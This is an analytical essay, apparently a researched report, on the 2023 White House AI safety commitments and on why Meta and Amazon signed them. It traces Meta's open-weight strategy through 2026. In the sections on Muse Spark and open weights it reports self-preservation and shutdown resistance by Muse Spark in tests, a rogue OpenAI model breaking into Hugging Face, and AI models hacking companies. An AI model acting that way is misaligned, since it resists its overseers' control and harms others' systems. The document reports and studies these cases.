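# Why Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Inflection and other companies signed the same AI safety pledges in 2023

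## What did the companies promise in 2023, and how much did the text demand?

The White House commitments are eight voluntary promises about the safety, security and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence (AI). Seven American companies accepted them on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. President Joe Biden's administration brokered the commitments while Congress was still debating how to regulate generative AI, software that writes text or makes pictures on request.

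The first seven companies to sign had little in common as businesses. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, a rival developer, sold access to their own models and warned that later ones could do catastrophic harm. Google also built its own models, while Microsoft depended largely on OpenAI's. Amazon sold cloud computing. Meta, the owner of Facebook, called the warnings exaggerated and gave away its model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run and modify a model. Inflection was a startup about a year old. The reason all seven accepted the same text depends partly on how much it demanded, since a company needs less reason to make an easy promise than a hard one.

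### The announcement of 21 July 2023

The talks began in May 2023, when Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not on the White House's list for that meeting. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network (2024) that the administration called the executives in to discuss the need for voluntary commitments, then worked on the commitments with the companies, which came back with them in July. In June, Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told a podcast that the companies were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023).

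The signatories helped shape what they signed, but it is unclear which promises they resisted. An Associated Press interviewer asked Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, whether any had been harder to get than others. In the interview, published in Fortune as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be coming 'fast'* (2023), Prabhakar named none and said that market realities limit how far an individual company can go.

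Biden announced the pledges in the Roosevelt Room of the White House, speaking for about five and a half minutes. In *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023*, David Smith (2023) of The Guardian relayed the White House's list of the executives present. They were Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; Kent Walker and Nick Clegg, the presidents of global affairs at Google and Meta; Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI; Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Inflection; and Adam Selipsky, who ran Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services. Only two of the three startups, Anthropic and Inflection, sent the head of the whole company. A photograph in Good Morning America (2023) shows all seven executives in a row beside the president, publicity that a year-old company could not easily have gotten on its own.

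Biden (2023) called the commitments "real" and "concrete" in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, but said the country would still need new laws, regulations and oversight. The text contained no penalty for breaking a promise. Some of the promises involved outside scrutiny, but O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Axios, in *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge*, found no benchmarks for judging success, and the White House could not give it a timeline for self-reporting or outside checks.

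Zients promised that the government would use "every lever" it had to enforce the commitments, but also said that legislation was needed, according to an NPR report on Michigan Public (2023). Buchanan later said that the companies had made their promises to the public as well as to the president, so anyone could hold them to those promises. People can do so only if they can see what a company is doing. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the arrangement two years later and called the lack of any monitoring mechanism a key design flaw.

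### The eight commitments

The White House published two documents that day. One was a press fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The other was the three-page text of the commitments, contained in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The two differ in important ways, and the list below follows the second.

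1. The companies would red-team their models, which means testing them by deliberately trying to make them behave harmfully. Both staff and independent experts would take part. The testers were to give significant attention to help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, help with hacking, control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias.
2. They would share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get round safeguards. To do this they would set up or join a forum.
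3. They would protect unreleased model weights from theft and leaks, by limiting access to staff who needed it, running a programme to detect insider threats, and storing the weights securely.
4. They would reward outsiders who found and reported weaknesses, through prizes, contests or the "bug bounty" schemes that software companies already ran.
5. They would develop ways for people to tell that audio or visual content came from an AI system, such as watermarks (signals embedded in the content) or provenance data (a record of where it came from), along with tools for checking whether a given item came from their own systems.
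6. They would publish a report with each significant new model, covering what it could do, where it fell short, what uses suited it, and how it had fared in safety tests.
7. They would give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and privacy. This item also took in protecting children and "empowering" the trust and safety teams who deal with abuse of a company's products.
8. They would develop advanced AI to help with problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats, and would support the education and training of students and workers.

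The promises differ widely in how much they demand. An outsider can see whether a company has published test results with a new model, but the eighth commitment only describes what an AI company would hope to be doing anyway. The seventh is so loose that Wang and colleagues, when they tried to turn it into criteria for scoring companies, asked what would count as a satisfactory advance in privacy or protection of children. Companies could start on the second by joining an industry group, and within five days four of the seven had founded one, the Frontier Model Forum.

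Experts told The New York Times that the companies' practices already reflected the commitments, in a report that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser carried as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*. The report described the rules as largely "the lowest common denominator", which each company could interpret differently. It said that the security promise, for example, did not specify what strict protection of a model meant, and that the companies had a commercial interest in guarding their intellectual property anyway.

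The pledges omit the subjects that would have cost the companies more. Axios listed the transparency of training data, payment to the creators of copyrighted work in that data, privacy rights, and the effect of AI on jobs. A company could have expected lawsuits or large bills over several of these. The companies also made no firm promise about how long the commitments would last, stating only that they "intend" them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force.

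### Which models the text covered

A sentence above the list limited the commitments more than any of the vague verbs in it did. It said that where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave the example of models more powerful overall than any then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

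This sentence applies to five of the eight commitments, those on red-teaming, weights, bounties, labelling and public reports, which all refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". None of the products people were using in July 2023 fell under these five. The other three, on information sharing, societal research and great challenges, concern the company as a whole and are not limited by it, but they are also the hardest to break. The press fact sheet has no scope sentence. It describes companies testing "their AI systems before their release", and someone who read only that would reasonably have assumed it meant the chatbots already on the market or the next ones to be released.

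The examples do not include Meta's Llama 2, Inflection's own model or any Microsoft model. That exempted no company, because the list is illustrative, and a future Meta model stronger than everything then available would have been in scope. The list does show how high the threshold was. A company whose best model trailed GPT-4 would have had to overtake GPT-4 before the five commitments applied to anything it made. Until then, it could appear with the president and do very little engineering work to meet the pledges.

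Under the July text, a signatory could release a model slightly weaker overall than GPT-4 to millions of people in the autumn of 2023 without having its own staff or outsiders red-team it. The company also did not have to run a bounty for the model's flaws, publish a report on its limits, or protect its weights. If the model also made images no better than DALL-E 2's, the company did not have to label them. Yet such a model would have been among the most capable in the world, with nearly all of GPT-4's potential for misuse.

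The word "overall" widens the gap. A model that was mediocre at most things but unusually good at chemistry could be more dangerous than GPT-4 in exactly the area the first commitment singles out, yet less powerful overall. The text includes no test for comparing models and doesn't specify who makes the comparison, so in practice each company would judge for itself.

"Current" is ambiguous too. If it means July 2023, the threshold was fixed and the leading companies' new models would soon exceed it. If it means the date of each release, the threshold rose with the industry and only a model that took the overall lead would be covered. Buchanan seems to have used the broader reading in 2024, when he cited the reports that accompanied Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude as examples of the commitments in practice. But companies may also publish such reports because customers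 and researchers expect them, so the reports do not establish what the sentence meant.

In September the administration rewrote the rule on which models were covered. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the eight new companies, the model-specific commitments apply to models more powerful overall than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". A model slightly weaker than GPT-4 would now be covered if it was more powerful than anything its maker had already produced. This rule was stricter for companies behind the frontier, because their next flagship would count however far it lagged the leaders, but it changed little for companies already at the frontier. Neither document specifies whether the new wording also applied to the July signatories.

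The September drafters loosened other parts. They added that companies have different responsibilities depending on their roles, and they made red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy law, regulations and contracts. Testers now had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". These changes suited a group that included a chip maker and several sellers of business software.

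### Weights, labels and test results

The best-known phrase on releasing model weights comes from the fact sheet, in which the companies accept that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". The White House repeated the phrase in September when it announced the second group of companies, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The commitment itself is even narrower, as it concerns "proprietary and unreleased" weights and aims to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release".

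The promise is about theft and leaks. It covers an employee who copies a model and posts it online, but not a company that posts the same file on purpose, though the consequences for the outside world may be identical and no one can take the file back in either case. The phrase "when security risks are considered" requires companies to think about the risks but sets no standard for what they should do next. Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, counted this among the most notable omissions. They were not surprised by it, because the seven companies disagreed about open release and had evidently not settled the matter. A firmer rule in either direction would probably have led at least one company not to sign, and the wording the administration chose left Meta free to continue as before.

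The detailed version also promised less on labelling than the fact sheet did. The fact sheet said users would know "when content is AI generated", but the detailed version covers only audio and visual content. Axios reported that day that the pledge extended to text, which the detailed version does not support. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the promise therefore left out written disinformation. They could not tell whether the reason was political or technical (text is hard to watermark reliably). The detailed version sensibly exempts material that no one would mistake for the real thing, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. A company whose models produced only text had nothing to label, so it could meet the fifth commitment without doing anything, as Wang and colleagues observed of several signatories.

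The largest gap is in the red-teaming commitment, which sounds the most like a safety rule. The companies promised to test their models, give attention to certain dangers and report on the results, but they did not promise to act on those results. A company could find that a new model gave real help to someone making a pathogen, disclose as much as it thought responsible, and release the model on schedule without breaking the commitment. Ee and O'Brien noted that nothing obliged a company to brief its senior people before deciding to release a model, or to let outside experts test the finished model instead of an earlier version that might change before launch, though they thought it natural to assume that test results would inform the decision. The fact sheet summarized this commitment under the heading "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public", but the text sets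 no threshold at which a product counts as unsafe.

Some lawyers and scholars thought critics were underrating the pledge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, and it has brought cases over broken promises to follow voluntary codes. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary published four days after the event, explained this argument in detail. It conceded that the wording had "wiggle room", but argued that the FTC looks at the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, and that senior officials of each company had affirmed the promises at the White House. The law firm DWT, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), also saw "some measure of accountability" in them. Nonnecke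 (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, added that a voluntary promise could produce more openness than a mandate stuck in litigation, because a law forcing companies to disclose the same information might fail in court as compelled speech, as a Maryland law on political advertising had.

The legal risk was small, but real enough for a careful general counsel to weigh. The commentary identified testing and public reporting as promises the FTC could enforce at once, but both are among the five that the scope sentence limits to future, stronger models. A company accused of breaking them could have pointed to that sentence, and the FTC would have had to argue that the public had never heard of it.

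### Evidence about motive

Signing required so little of a company that the signature alone is weak evidence of what it believed. A company could sign whether it was convinced that advanced AI might kill people or thought the idea absurd. To explain why a particular company signed, an outsider has to look at what it said, what it stood to gain and what it did later.

Company statements are the most direct of these sources and the most heavily managed. On the day of the announcement, Clegg said that Meta was "pleased to make these voluntary commitments alongside others in the sector" and called them a first step and a model for other governments. Brad Smith spoke of a foundation for keeping AI's promise ahead of its risks. Anna Makanju of OpenAI described the announcement as part of OpenAI's continuing work with governments. These statements were written for publication at an event the White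 House had arranged, and no company was going to say there that it had signed to avoid something worse. Statements are more useful where a company departed from the common script or said something awkward to a different audience.

Commercial interest is easier to establish from outside. According to the New York Times report, the pledge was a way for all the companies to forestall or shape legislation by policing themselves, and to signal that they were handling the technology thoughtfully. That is plausible, but having a motive does not show that a company acted on it. Fear of regulation could also lead a company either to sign, in the hope of delaying it, or to refuse, so as not to give lawmakers a draft. And a purpose that all seven shared cannot explain why their reasons might have differed.

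Later conduct is useful evidence of what the companies intended because keeping a promise can be expensive. A company that kept an expensive promise for years probably meant something by it, though it might have done the same without a pledge. A company that dropped a promise may have meant it at the time and later changed its leadership or strategy. Much of the conduct is also not public. Wang and colleagues scored the signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024, and acknowledged that only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. A low score can therefore mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without publishing it, which might be prudent for the security of model weights.

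Internal papers could settle some of this, but no record of any company's private deliberation over whether to sign appears to be public. Lawsuits have brought out other documents from the period. In a copyright case, a court unsealed messages in which Meta's AI staff discussed catching up with GPT-4. Slashdot's *'Mistral is Peanuts For Us'* quotes one from October 2023: "We need to learn how to build frontier and win this race." The 2026 trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, produced emails, diary entries and text messages, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described what they and the witnesses revealed about Altman's brief removal by OpenAI's board in 2023. These papers show what people at two of the signatories cared about that year, but the reported passages do not mention the pledge. Buchanan's interview is still the closest thing to an inside account of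 how the commitments came about, and Buchanan was speaking for the government that had asked for them.

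## Why did Meta sign while saying the dangers were exaggerated?

During the week of the White House event, Meta argued that AI was still too weak to fear. On Tuesday, 18 July 2023, it released Llama 2, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next). The model had open weights, meaning anyone could download them. On Wednesday Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told BBC radio that such models were in many ways "quite stupid". On Friday Clegg went to the White House, where Meta accepted the commitments.

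### What Meta said in 2023

Clegg's main argument was that many warnings about threats to humanity concerned models that did not exist yet, ones that could think for themselves and reproduce, according to The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’*. Wendy Hall, co-chair of the British government's AI review, had claimed that releasing Llama 2 was like giving people a template for a nuclear bomb, which Clegg dismissed as "complete hyperbole". *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually ‘quite stupid’* (Taylor, 2023) quoted Clegg comparing the models to "great gigantic auto-fill tools" in the same interview.

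The two reports differ on how safe Clegg said Llama 2 was. The Irish Times reported that he called it safer than any other large language model available on the internet. Taylor quotes him directly as comparing it only with other models "which have been open-sourced", a much weaker claim because it leaves out ChatGPT and every other product whose maker controlled access. Clegg also said that 350 people had spent several months stress-testing Meta's models.

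Clegg told Axios in *Meta's double-headed Llama* that Llama 2 was not a frontier model, the industry's term for models at least as capable as the best already released. He said tests of whether it would help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons had found only "very marginal" problems, which Meta could easily fix. He added that Meta was not trying to build "all-singing, all-dancing artificial general intelligence" and that its models were "much, much dumber than that". But in January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company's long-term aim was to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly", as Clegg reported on Meta's site in *On AI, Progress and Vigilance Can Go Hand in Hand*.

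Clegg did tell NPR, in an interview carried by the Georgia broadcaster GPB, that AI models might one day become extremely powerful, and that "we should keep them under lock and key" if they did. He said governments, not the industry, should then decide whether companies could release them openly. He did not know whether such models would come in 24 months or 24 years. National Technology News' *Openness around AI is ‘the way forward’* reports that Clegg made a similar case in the Financial Times, where he argued that a few large corporations could not keep such a basic technology to themselves and that openness let outsiders examine and improve it. He wrote that more advanced models "may necessitate a different response", but that there was time for both the technology and the safeguards to develop.

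Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was much blunter, calling fears of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". Taylor quoted the remark without naming him, attributing it to one of the three "godfathers of AI", a nickname for the researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award. Zuckerberg defended the release of Llama 2 on different grounds, saying that it would "unlock more progress".

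Clegg's language was more careful at the White House. In his full statement, quoted in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, he welcomed the process and said powerful technologies "need to be built and deployed responsibly". He did not mention weapons, loss of control or the release of weights. He also called on technology companies to be transparent about how their systems work, which was easier for Meta to say than for OpenAI or Google because Meta had just published a model.

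After Meta signed, Clegg was soon playing down the dangers of AI again. Shortly before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park that November, he compared fears of AI to earlier "moral panics" over video games, radio and the bicycle (Hogg 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears...*). He also described a "Dutch auction" in which critics tried to outdo one another with outlandish predictions. Meta's reason for signing was evidently not that it had given up its scepticism.

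### Why giving a model away could pay

Clegg told NPR, "We're not a charity," and then conceded that it might sound odd for Meta to give away something so expensive to build. He said the release combined "open innovation and self-interest".

Meta earns almost all its revenue from advertising on services such as Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI sells access to its models, so if it published the weights, many of its customers could run the models themselves or buy access from a cheaper host. In 2023 Meta had no comparable income to lose. Zuckerberg made this argument in a 2024 essay, writing that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*).

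Open release also brings in outside labour. Developers who download a model find its faults, make it run faster on cheaper machines, and build tools around it. Meta can then use the improvements in its own products, a process Clegg called "a kind of flywheel". The company had seen this work with PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI systems that it released openly and that became a standard in the field. When engineers elsewhere use Meta's tools, new recruits already know them and chip makers have a reason to support them.

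The third benefit is that each free release lowers the prices rivals such as OpenAI and Google can charge, because a business that can download a decent model for free will pay less for a somewhat better one. Meta gains from this even if it never sells a model, because it uses AI in its own apps and would prefer not to depend on a supplier that can set prices. Clegg did not make this argument in public. But Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told an interviewer that many large companies would find it convenient not to have to compete with open models, according to Hogg. Axios described Meta's open releases as a way to catch up with ChatGPT.

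Open-sourcing its models suits a company that is behind and has no paying customers for them, because it gives away little when rivals already have something better. A company that led the field and charged for access would have more to lose. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that competition would be fierce enough that open-sourcing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage", as quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*.

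### Four explanations for the signature

The simplest explanation is that the pledge did not require Meta to change its strategy. FedScoop reported that day that the security promise covered "unreleased and proprietary" weights, and Meta had published Llama 2's weights three days earlier. The testing and reporting promises applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so if Llama 2 was not a frontier model, as Clegg insisted, most of the pledge did not apply to it. Meta was also already doing some of the promised work. Besides the 350 testers, it planned to submit its Llama models to a hacking contest at the DEF CON security conference in August, and it published a paper on Llama 2's safety tests.

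This explains why Meta had little reason to refuse, but not why it signed. The text also carried some risk for Meta, because the promises would apply to a future Meta model that surpassed its competitors, and by January 2024 Zuckerberg was saying publicly that the company wanted to build general intelligence. There is also no public evidence that Meta asked for the narrow wording on weights.

Meta also had an interest in defending the open release of models, which had influential opponents in 2023. OpenAI had reversed its policy of openness that March, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, later called the earlier policy "wrong", according to Taylor. Axios reported that government experts feared that free, modifiable models could hasten the arrival of engineered bioweapons. A licensing regime, under which a company would need government permission to build or deploy the most capable models,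 could have been especially hard on Meta. A regulator can impose conditions on a service that a company runs, but those conditions have little effect once strangers hold the weights. A voluntary pledge that let each company decide what to release was far better for Meta, and it set a precedent.

On the day of signing, Clegg called the commitments a model for other governments, and in a January 2024 article he cited them as an encouraging example of a national framework. In the same article, he called openness "the best antidote to the fears surrounding AI". He had also told NPR that governments should regulate the uses of the technology rather than the technology itself.

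This explanation has two problems. First, the pledge did not endorse open release, and its commitments to test for weapons risks and self-copying gave officials a list of reasons to restrict such releases. Second, Clegg volunteered that governments should decide whether superintelligent models are released openly, which is an odd concession from someone trying to keep governments out, though a small one if those models were 24 years away. The pledge did not hold off regulation for long. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Hogg reported Clegg warning against premature regulation that same week.

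Reputation may have mattered more to Meta than to a startup with no past. In May 2023 the Irish data protection regulator had fined it €1.2 billion for transferring European users' data to servers in the United States. The Irish Times ended its report on Llama 2 with the fine, as background to existing questions about trust in Meta. The White House had also left Meta off its list for a meeting with AI chief executives in May. Meta was asking the public to accept releases it could not reverse, so it had good reason to appear beside the president with its better-regarded competitors. Clegg linked AI to the company's old disputes, calling the models "the sword and the shield" and crediting AI with reducing hate speech on Facebook.

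This evidence is circumstantial, however. Neither Clegg's statement nor the later article described the pledge as a way to repair Meta's standing, and several other signatories had long-running disputes with regulators too. A company that wanted above all to look cautious would probably not have released Llama 2 that week and had its chief spokesman mock the warnings on the radio.

Meta could also have signed because it thought some of the dangers were real. Clegg conceded that people might use the models for fraud and disinformation. In June 2023, Meta dropped a plan to release an open version of Voicebox, a system that reproduces human voices, because it feared people would use it to deceive others. That decision is better evidence of concern than any statement, because Meta gave up the benefits it claimed for openness with no obvious commercial reason to do so. The promises on bias, privacy,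 child protection and labelling AI-made audio all fit a company that worried about present harms and thought talk of extinction was a distraction.

But the more specific half of the pledge was mainly about future models. Clegg told the BBC on the Wednesday that AI able to "reproduce itself" was part of a vision of systems that did not exist. Two days later, Meta promised that when it tested models beyond the current frontier, it would consider whether they could copy themselves. Llama 2 was exempt, though Clegg admitted that people could misuse it. A company can sensibly test for a danger it considers remote, so signing was not dishonest. Still, concern about present harms cannot fully explain why Meta accepted promises that mostly exempted present models.

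Of the four, defending open release is the most likely positive motive, because Clegg kept using the pledge for that purpose. He could do so only because the pledge did not restrict open weights. This is an inference from public statements, and Meta's internal reasons may have been more mundane, such as not wanting to be the only large company missing from the announcement.

### Open weights and the promise to protect weights

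Critics of open release thought Meta's practice made the security promise meaningless, since anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to drop its safeguards. Hall complained that nobody could regulate a model released this way. Meta's acceptable use policy forbade certain uses, but Axios noted that Meta would struggle to enforce it, partly because Llama 2 could run on people's own devices.

The pledge to protect "unreleased" model weights did not literally cover weights Meta had published, but Meta did not rely on that argument. Clegg argued that the model was too weak to be very dangerous and that others were releasing models anyway. He also argued that openness improved safety, because thousands of outside developers would find flaws that a company's own staff would miss. Zuckerberg added in 2024 that governments and large institutions would always have more computing power than criminals,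 so they would keep the advantage if everyone had similar models.

The argument that outside scrutiny makes models safer comes from open-source software, and the comparison only partly holds. When a volunteer finds a security flaw in an open-source web browser, its maintainers publish a fix and users install it. If a volunteer finds that Llama 2 will help with a scam, Meta can correct the next model, but the scammer can keep using the old one. So scrutiny improves later models more than it protects people from the one already published.

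Some evidence from cybersecurity supports Zuckerberg's argument about defenders. In 2026, a rogue OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restricted security work, BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported. The argument is harder to make for biology, because defenders can patch a computer system within hours of finding a flaw, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer.

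Clegg's claim about weak models was probably the best reply in 2023, but it would become less convincing as models improved. Clegg had acknowledged this in his "lock and key" remark. The dispute was therefore partly about the future, and it was unclear how Meta would behave once it had a model that its own staff considered dangerous.

### The closed Muse Spark

Meta had such a model by April 2026, after its commitment to openness had weakened. In 2024 Zuckerberg had called open source necessary for a good AI future. Then Llama 4, released with open weights in April 2025, flopped. Meta later admitted using specialized, unreleased versions to raise its published test scores (Kahn 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). In June 2025 the company paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company that had signed the pledges in September 2023, and hired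 its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new superintelligence laboratory. The following month Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence.

Meta released Muse Spark, the laboratory's first model, on 8 April 2026 without its weights. The model ran Meta's own assistant, and only selected partners could connect their software to it through an application programming interface (API). Kahn pointed out that this made it more closed than rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open later versions, and Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

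Meta made the safety case in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026. Its testers concluded that without safeguards the model probably reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons under Meta's own framework. They could not rule out that a public release would contribute materially to an attack. Meta then added protections and judged that they reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower", which its rules required before launch. With these protections, the system refused 98% of requests on one biological benchmark.

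Meta's conclusion applied to the model as deployed inside Meta AI, its assistant. The protection came partly from training the model to refuse dangerous requests and partly from systems that spot persistent misuse and monitor suspicious users over time. Those systems work only if Meta runs the model and can see what people ask it. Someone with a downloaded copy would escape the monitoring and could try to train the refusals away. This is a real safety reason to withhold the weights, and it is close to the one critics had given Meta in 2023.

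Some figures in the same report could support releasing Muse Spark's weights. Meta compared the model with three unnamed open models on obstacles to making a chemical or biological weapon. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on the chemical test, against 53.3 for the strongest open model. On the biological test the open model scored higher, 56.3 to 50.0, and the two tied at 92.0 on carrying out the practical steps. A malicious user could therefore already download something roughly as helpful. On that view, releasing the weights would have added only a little danger.

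By this time Meta was also testing for dangers that Clegg had attributed to models that did not exist. The report has a long section on loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer oversee or stop an AI system. In controlled tests, Muse Spark showed some tendency to preserve itself and resist being shut down. It scored 47.7 on a benchmark for agentic misalignment, which measures whether a model acts against the people it works for when given tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Meta still rated the overall risk of losing control as moderate or lower, because the model lacked the abilities it would need to escape human control. Clegg's Financial Times article had allowed for this kind of change in response.

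### Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open and the limits of openness

On 10 August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. Meta trained it by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, here the proprietary Muse Spark. Meta also promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) described as the company's most advanced model on the market at the time.

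That day Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word manifesto, *The Future is for Everyone*, which made a very different case for openness from Clegg's in 2023. Clegg had said that the models were too stupid to be dangerous. Zuckerberg expected people to be using superintelligence within the next few years, and argued that its power made wide distribution essential. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would improve. He applied the same logic to hackers and businesses, and to AI itself, because many competing systems would check one another. He also complained that the way people developing AI talked about it was "so filled with doom", so Meta was still sceptical of the alarm, though no longer on the grounds that the models were stupid.

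Zuckerberg was more hesitant about biological risk in the manifesto. He called for "additional humility", noted that few attacks of this kind had happened, and said that Meta should change its strategy if harmful examples began to appear. In the meantime, he said, governments should control dangerous physical materials and speed up the approval of cures. Waiting for examples is reasonable when people can correct the harm afterwards, but no one can withdraw a model's weights after an attack. Zuckerberg also announced that an independent board would approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and check whether releases met them, according to Axios's *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026).

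Critics were unpersuaded. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quoted Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause in advanced AI development. Aguirre noted that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open AI matters for security, but said that if everyone used Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit.

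Meta also had commercial reasons for the return. Chinese companies led in open-weight models, and businesses were looking for cheaper alternatives to the leading closed ones. Nolan suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that openness gave it a political argument for government support. Zuckerberg was asking Washington to loosen limits on distillation and on the data American companies could use for training.

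Meta kept its promise to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, but only after it had a better model to sell. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would open the weights. On 12 October Meta introduced Muse Wonder and a larger version, which *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) described as the company's most capable models. Developers could use Muse Wonder only through Meta's API and its coding product, and the larger version was for subscribers. Three days later Meta published the weights of version 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open, which *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (PyTorch, 2026) confirmed was the same model.

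Muse Spark Open was still a substantial model to give away. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had 816 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and could run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta had given the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and said it met the framework's thresholds for release. The licence let many developers use it for free but limited commercial use, whereas Muse Glimmer had come with a standard open-source licence. According to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026), Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

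The manifesto is hard to reconcile with that policy, because Zuckerberg wrote in it that the most dangerous outcome would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Outsiders can pay to use Muse Wonder, so Meta is not strictly keeping it for itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic can say the same of their models. Zuckerberg also wrote that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", whereas in 2024 he had said that releasing a model gave away no massive advantage. By the time he wrote the manifesto, Meta had begun to sell access to models, which gave it the kind of revenue that open release could undercut.

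Safety may have influenced particular decisions. Clegg never promised in 2023 that Meta would open everything, and Meta withheld Voicebox when it had little to gain by doing so. But safety alone does not easily explain what Meta did in 2026. It kept the first Muse Spark closed in April, when its testers thought the unprotected model was probably high-risk, and published the weights of a newer version six months later. The extra safety training may have made the difference, although a determined user of open weights has a better chance of removing that protection than any other. The commercial explanation needs fewer assumptions, because Meta gave models away when it had none to sell and has kept the best ones for paying customers since it began selling them.

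That pattern makes it unlikely that Meta signed in 2023 to protect a fixed principle of openness. Openness was a strategy that Clegg and Zuckerberg could sincerely defend while it suited the business. The White House text let the company open or close its models as its interests changed.

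## Why did Amazon sign as a seller of cloud services?

Amazon could make money from both open and closed models, so it had less at stake than Meta in the debate over which was better. In mid-2023 its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rented out computing power and sold access to other developers' models through a new service, Bedrock. By that autumn Bedrock customers could choose among Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and models from Cohere, Stability AI and AI21 Labs, according to Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its submission to the British government before the Bletchley Park meeting.

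Amazon also had its own, much less prominent models, called Titan. The White House was generous to include them among its examples of frontier models, since in the autumn Amazon was still offering Titan's text models only to selected customers, as a preview.

Amazon sent Selipsky, the head of AWS, to represent it at the White House. This suggests that Amazon saw the pledge as a matter for its cloud business, but he may just have been the executive who was available that Friday.

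### The statement of 21 July

Amazon announced that it had joined the president in a commitment to "continue promoting" safe AI, wording that did not promise any change. It also called the commitments "forward-looking" and said they were aligned with the way it already developed AI.

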